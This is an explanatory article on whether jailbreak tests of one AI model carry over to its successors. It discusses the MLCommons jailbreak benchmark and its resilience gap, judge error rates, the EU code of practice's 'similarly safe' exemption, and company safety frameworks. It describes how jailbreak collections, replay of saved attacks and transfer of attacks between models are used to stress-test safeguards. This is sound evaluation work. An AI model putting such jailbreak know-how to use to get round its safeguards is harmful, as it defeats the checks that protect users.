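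Failures on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier networks had misclassified, transferred much less well to a model trained in a new way. In 2021, OpenAI compared ResNet-101 with CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text from the internet. Both classified 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-101 scored only 2.7%, while CLIP scored 77.1%, about the same as on ordinary pictures.

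CLIP could still have had many weaknesses, because nobody had selected the photographs to defeat it. To build an equivalent of ImageNet-A for CLIP, researchers would have had to collect photographs that CLIP misclassified. ResNet-50's score is also uninformative, because the selection guaranteed that it would be close to zero.

Adversarial NLI, a language test from the same period, stayed hard for longer. People read a passage and wrote a sentence, trying to make a model misjudge whether the passage supported the sentence, contradicted it or did neither. They did this over three rounds against progressively stronger models. GPT-3 was not one of those models, but in 2020 it scored only about 40% on the third round, where guessing would have scored about 33%. Google's PaLM 2 reached about 67% in 2023. Many of the examples evidently required a skill that GPT-3 also lacked, rather than exploiting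 quirks of the models that people had attacked.

A successor may resist nearly all the prompts in a jailbreak collection without being safer if those prompts depend on its predecessor's quirks. Prompts that depend on something more general, such as weak rules about fiction, may remain useful for several generations. Testers can't tell which kind they have from the predecessor's results alone, so they need to try the collection on several unrelated models.

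### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that produces AI benchmarks, has tried to control for several of these errors. Version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark covers eight open-weight models and 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories. Each model receives every request in plain form and again inside known jailbreaks. The main measure is the difference, called the resilience gap:

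resilience gap = unsafe responses under attack − unsafe responses to plain requests

Across all models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests, the control, to 18.65% under attack. Under attack, they were about as common for violent crime (16.67%) as for sexual content (17.67%). But the rates for plain requests were 1.56% and 20.31%, so the jailbreaks accounted for nearly all the failures on violent crime and apparently none of those on sexual content.

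Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues can't yet say whether these models recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or gave disguised answers that the judge couldn't decode. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failure against the old public template shows that it is not robust in general. An average can hide this kind of failure. If one of the benchmark's 11 scored attacks always worked and the others never did, the average success rate would be only 9%.

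How MLCommons built the attacks may also have favoured newer models. It chose the settings that worked best on Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 7B. The first two are older models from the developers of Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some attacks refine a prompt by querying a model repeatedly, and MLCommons did this refining on models outside the panel. This keeps the comparison between the eight models fair, but the benchmark therefore tests whether finished prompts transfer. It includes the plain-request control and something close to replay, but no attack that adapts to the model under test.

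The separation failed for one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which was on the panel and had also been used to generate the prompts for an attack. MLCommons discovered the overlap after the tests and kept the result after calculating that removing the attack would not change the model's grade.

MLCommons keeps the attack prompts and the judge's configuration private to limit leakage. The underlying requests still come from a public practice set of about 12,000 prompts, though MLCommons plans to switch to a private set. It chose requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely, so the selection depends less on the quirks of any one model.

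The judge remains the weakest part. On a set of responses that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because then even a perfectly safe model would have a measured rate of unsafe responses of about 37.9%, and the actual average was 18.65%. The labelled set probably contained more difficult responses and fewer plain refusals. The published error rates therefore can't simply be used to correct the benchmark's results. MLCommons instead grades each model relative to a fixed reference model, which removes errors that affect all models equally but not those that affect some more than others.

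The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version, 0.5, and 7.57 points in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues warn against treating the fall as progress. The models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions. Among the three smaller models in version 1.0, the average gap was still about 21 points.

### The case for reuse

Full testing takes time that developers and outside testers often lack. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to meet part of the AI Act, treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. If a developer releases a small update every month, a new evaluation of that length would take up nearly all the time between releases.

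Rushing can also make the tests worse. In the published history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that the delay allowed better tests. Some evaluations still left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A few thorough evaluations may therefore be more informative than many shallow ones, even if developers have to rely on a predecessor's results for some models.

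How large a developer considers an update is an unreliable guide to how much the model's weaknesses have changed. There is some evidence from closely related models that small changes leave weaknesses mostly intact, since only reordering the safety-training examples barely changed which jailbreaks worked. But developers usually update a model to change its behaviour, and Fable 5.1, a point release, coincided with a rise in successful attacks.

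### The EU rules on similar models

The EU code lets some models rely on the assessment of another. Its safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. As Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

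- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause that harm.
- Its scores on relevant benchmarks are "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of a safe reference model, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- It has "no known differences", for example in architecture, capabilities or safety measures, that the developer could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

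The reference model must normally have passed a full assessment. A model that was already on the market when the chapter appeared can also qualify if there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. In either case, the developer must know enough about the model and allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

Most major successors would fail the benchmark condition because they are more capable than their predecessors, so the exemption is more likely to apply to smaller models and minor updates. A capability limit makes sense for these because a model that can't help with a dangerous task poses little risk even if somebody jailbreaks it. But a reference model may be acceptable only because of its safeguards. A new model with the same capabilities and weaker safeguards would then be more dangerous, and capability benchmarks wouldn't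 reveal the difference.

The third condition is meant to catch such cases, but it covers only differences that the developer knows about and could expect to matter. A developer could retrain a model and wrongly believe that its safeguards were unchanged, and the Gemma and Fable regressions suggest that this is a realistic danger. Attacking the new model is the most direct way to find out whether its safeguards have changed.

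The exemption also reduces the chance that anyone else will find the problem. A developer must normally bring in independent evaluators, but not for a risk on which the model counts as similarly safe. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in Future of Life Institute's online copy of the rules, also exempts the developer from giving outside researchers free access to the model after release. If the model qualifies on every identified risk, the developer can also skip the report otherwise due at least every six months for its most capable models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model reports either. The developer must still run its own evaluations and justify the comparison to the EU's AI Office.

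If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it had skipped. Six months is a long time if the model lost its status because of a new jailbreak, since testers could try that jailbreak on the similar model within minutes.

The code's rules for updating an assessment fit the evidence better. Developers must revise their reports if they have reasonable grounds to think that the case for a model's safety no longer holds. The Future of Life Institute's copy lists examples of such grounds, including further training, new tools, more inference compute, new uses and serious incidents involving a similar model. Experiments have shown that the first three can change how well attacks work. The examples also include better evaluation methods, so a new attack could make an old assessment inadequate even if the model has stayed the same.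 When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

Under the code, developers do not have to repeat parts of a model's earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", and they judge for themselves which parts those are. The four tests are one way to check. If the replay and the old method give similar results on the updated model, there is a good case for keeping the old conclusions about those attacks. If the results differ, the old assessment is out of date, and the developer has found this out with a fraction of the work a full assessment would take.

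### Company frameworks

Anthropic no longer ties its main risk analysis to individual releases. Since February 2026, its Risk Reports have covered all its deployed models, and they come out every three to six months, according to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. Anthropic can also issue updates about single models between reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in its recommendations for the whole industry, allows developers to use "a single analysis covering a broad category of models" instead of a new one for every release.

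A shared analysis works best for what the models share, such as a filter or a monitoring system. It is less convincing for the models' own resistance to jailbreaks, since even repeating a training run can produce different weak points.

Anthropic also promises to keep its filters against chemical and biological misuse "at least as robust as" the original ones, called Constitutional Classifiers. To verify this, testers would have to run the same attacks, with the same budget, against the original filters and their replacements. Even equally robust filters might protect less over time, because attackers improve. The same policy recommends a stricter standard for the industry, that developers make a strong case that their measures are difficult to circumvent reliably and sustainably through jailbreaking. That standard depends on what attackers can do now, so a developer can't meet it with last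 year's results alone.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, from September 2025. OpenAI's version 2 applies to a new or updated deployment if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. It can also apply when OpenAI changes how it deploys an existing model, for example by releasing the weights. Google DeepMind's original framework, from 2024, used a simpler schedule. The company aimed to test its models after every three months of progress in fine-tuning and after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.

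These triggers respond mainly to growth in capability. They are useful for deciding when a model might become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but they can miss a loss of robustness in a model whose capabilities have hardly changed. The choice of trigger could also depend on which part of the system has changed:

| Change since the last assessment | Old evidence that can still stand | What needs testing |
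|---|---|---|
| None, but new attacks have appeared | Results for the old attacks | The new attacks |
| New filter, same model | Results for the model without filters | The whole system, including ways past the filter |
| Further training of the same model | Saved attacks and known weaknesses, as places to start | Plain requests, replay and old methods, then a new search if safety depends on the safeguards |
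| New pretraining run or architecture | Harmful requests, attack methods and human labels for checking the judge | All four tests |

Most of the saving comes from running the replay before the search. If the replay succeeds, the developer can learn within an hour that the successor needs more work, and can postpone the resource-intensive search until it has fixed the problem. The developer still has to run the search if the replay fails.
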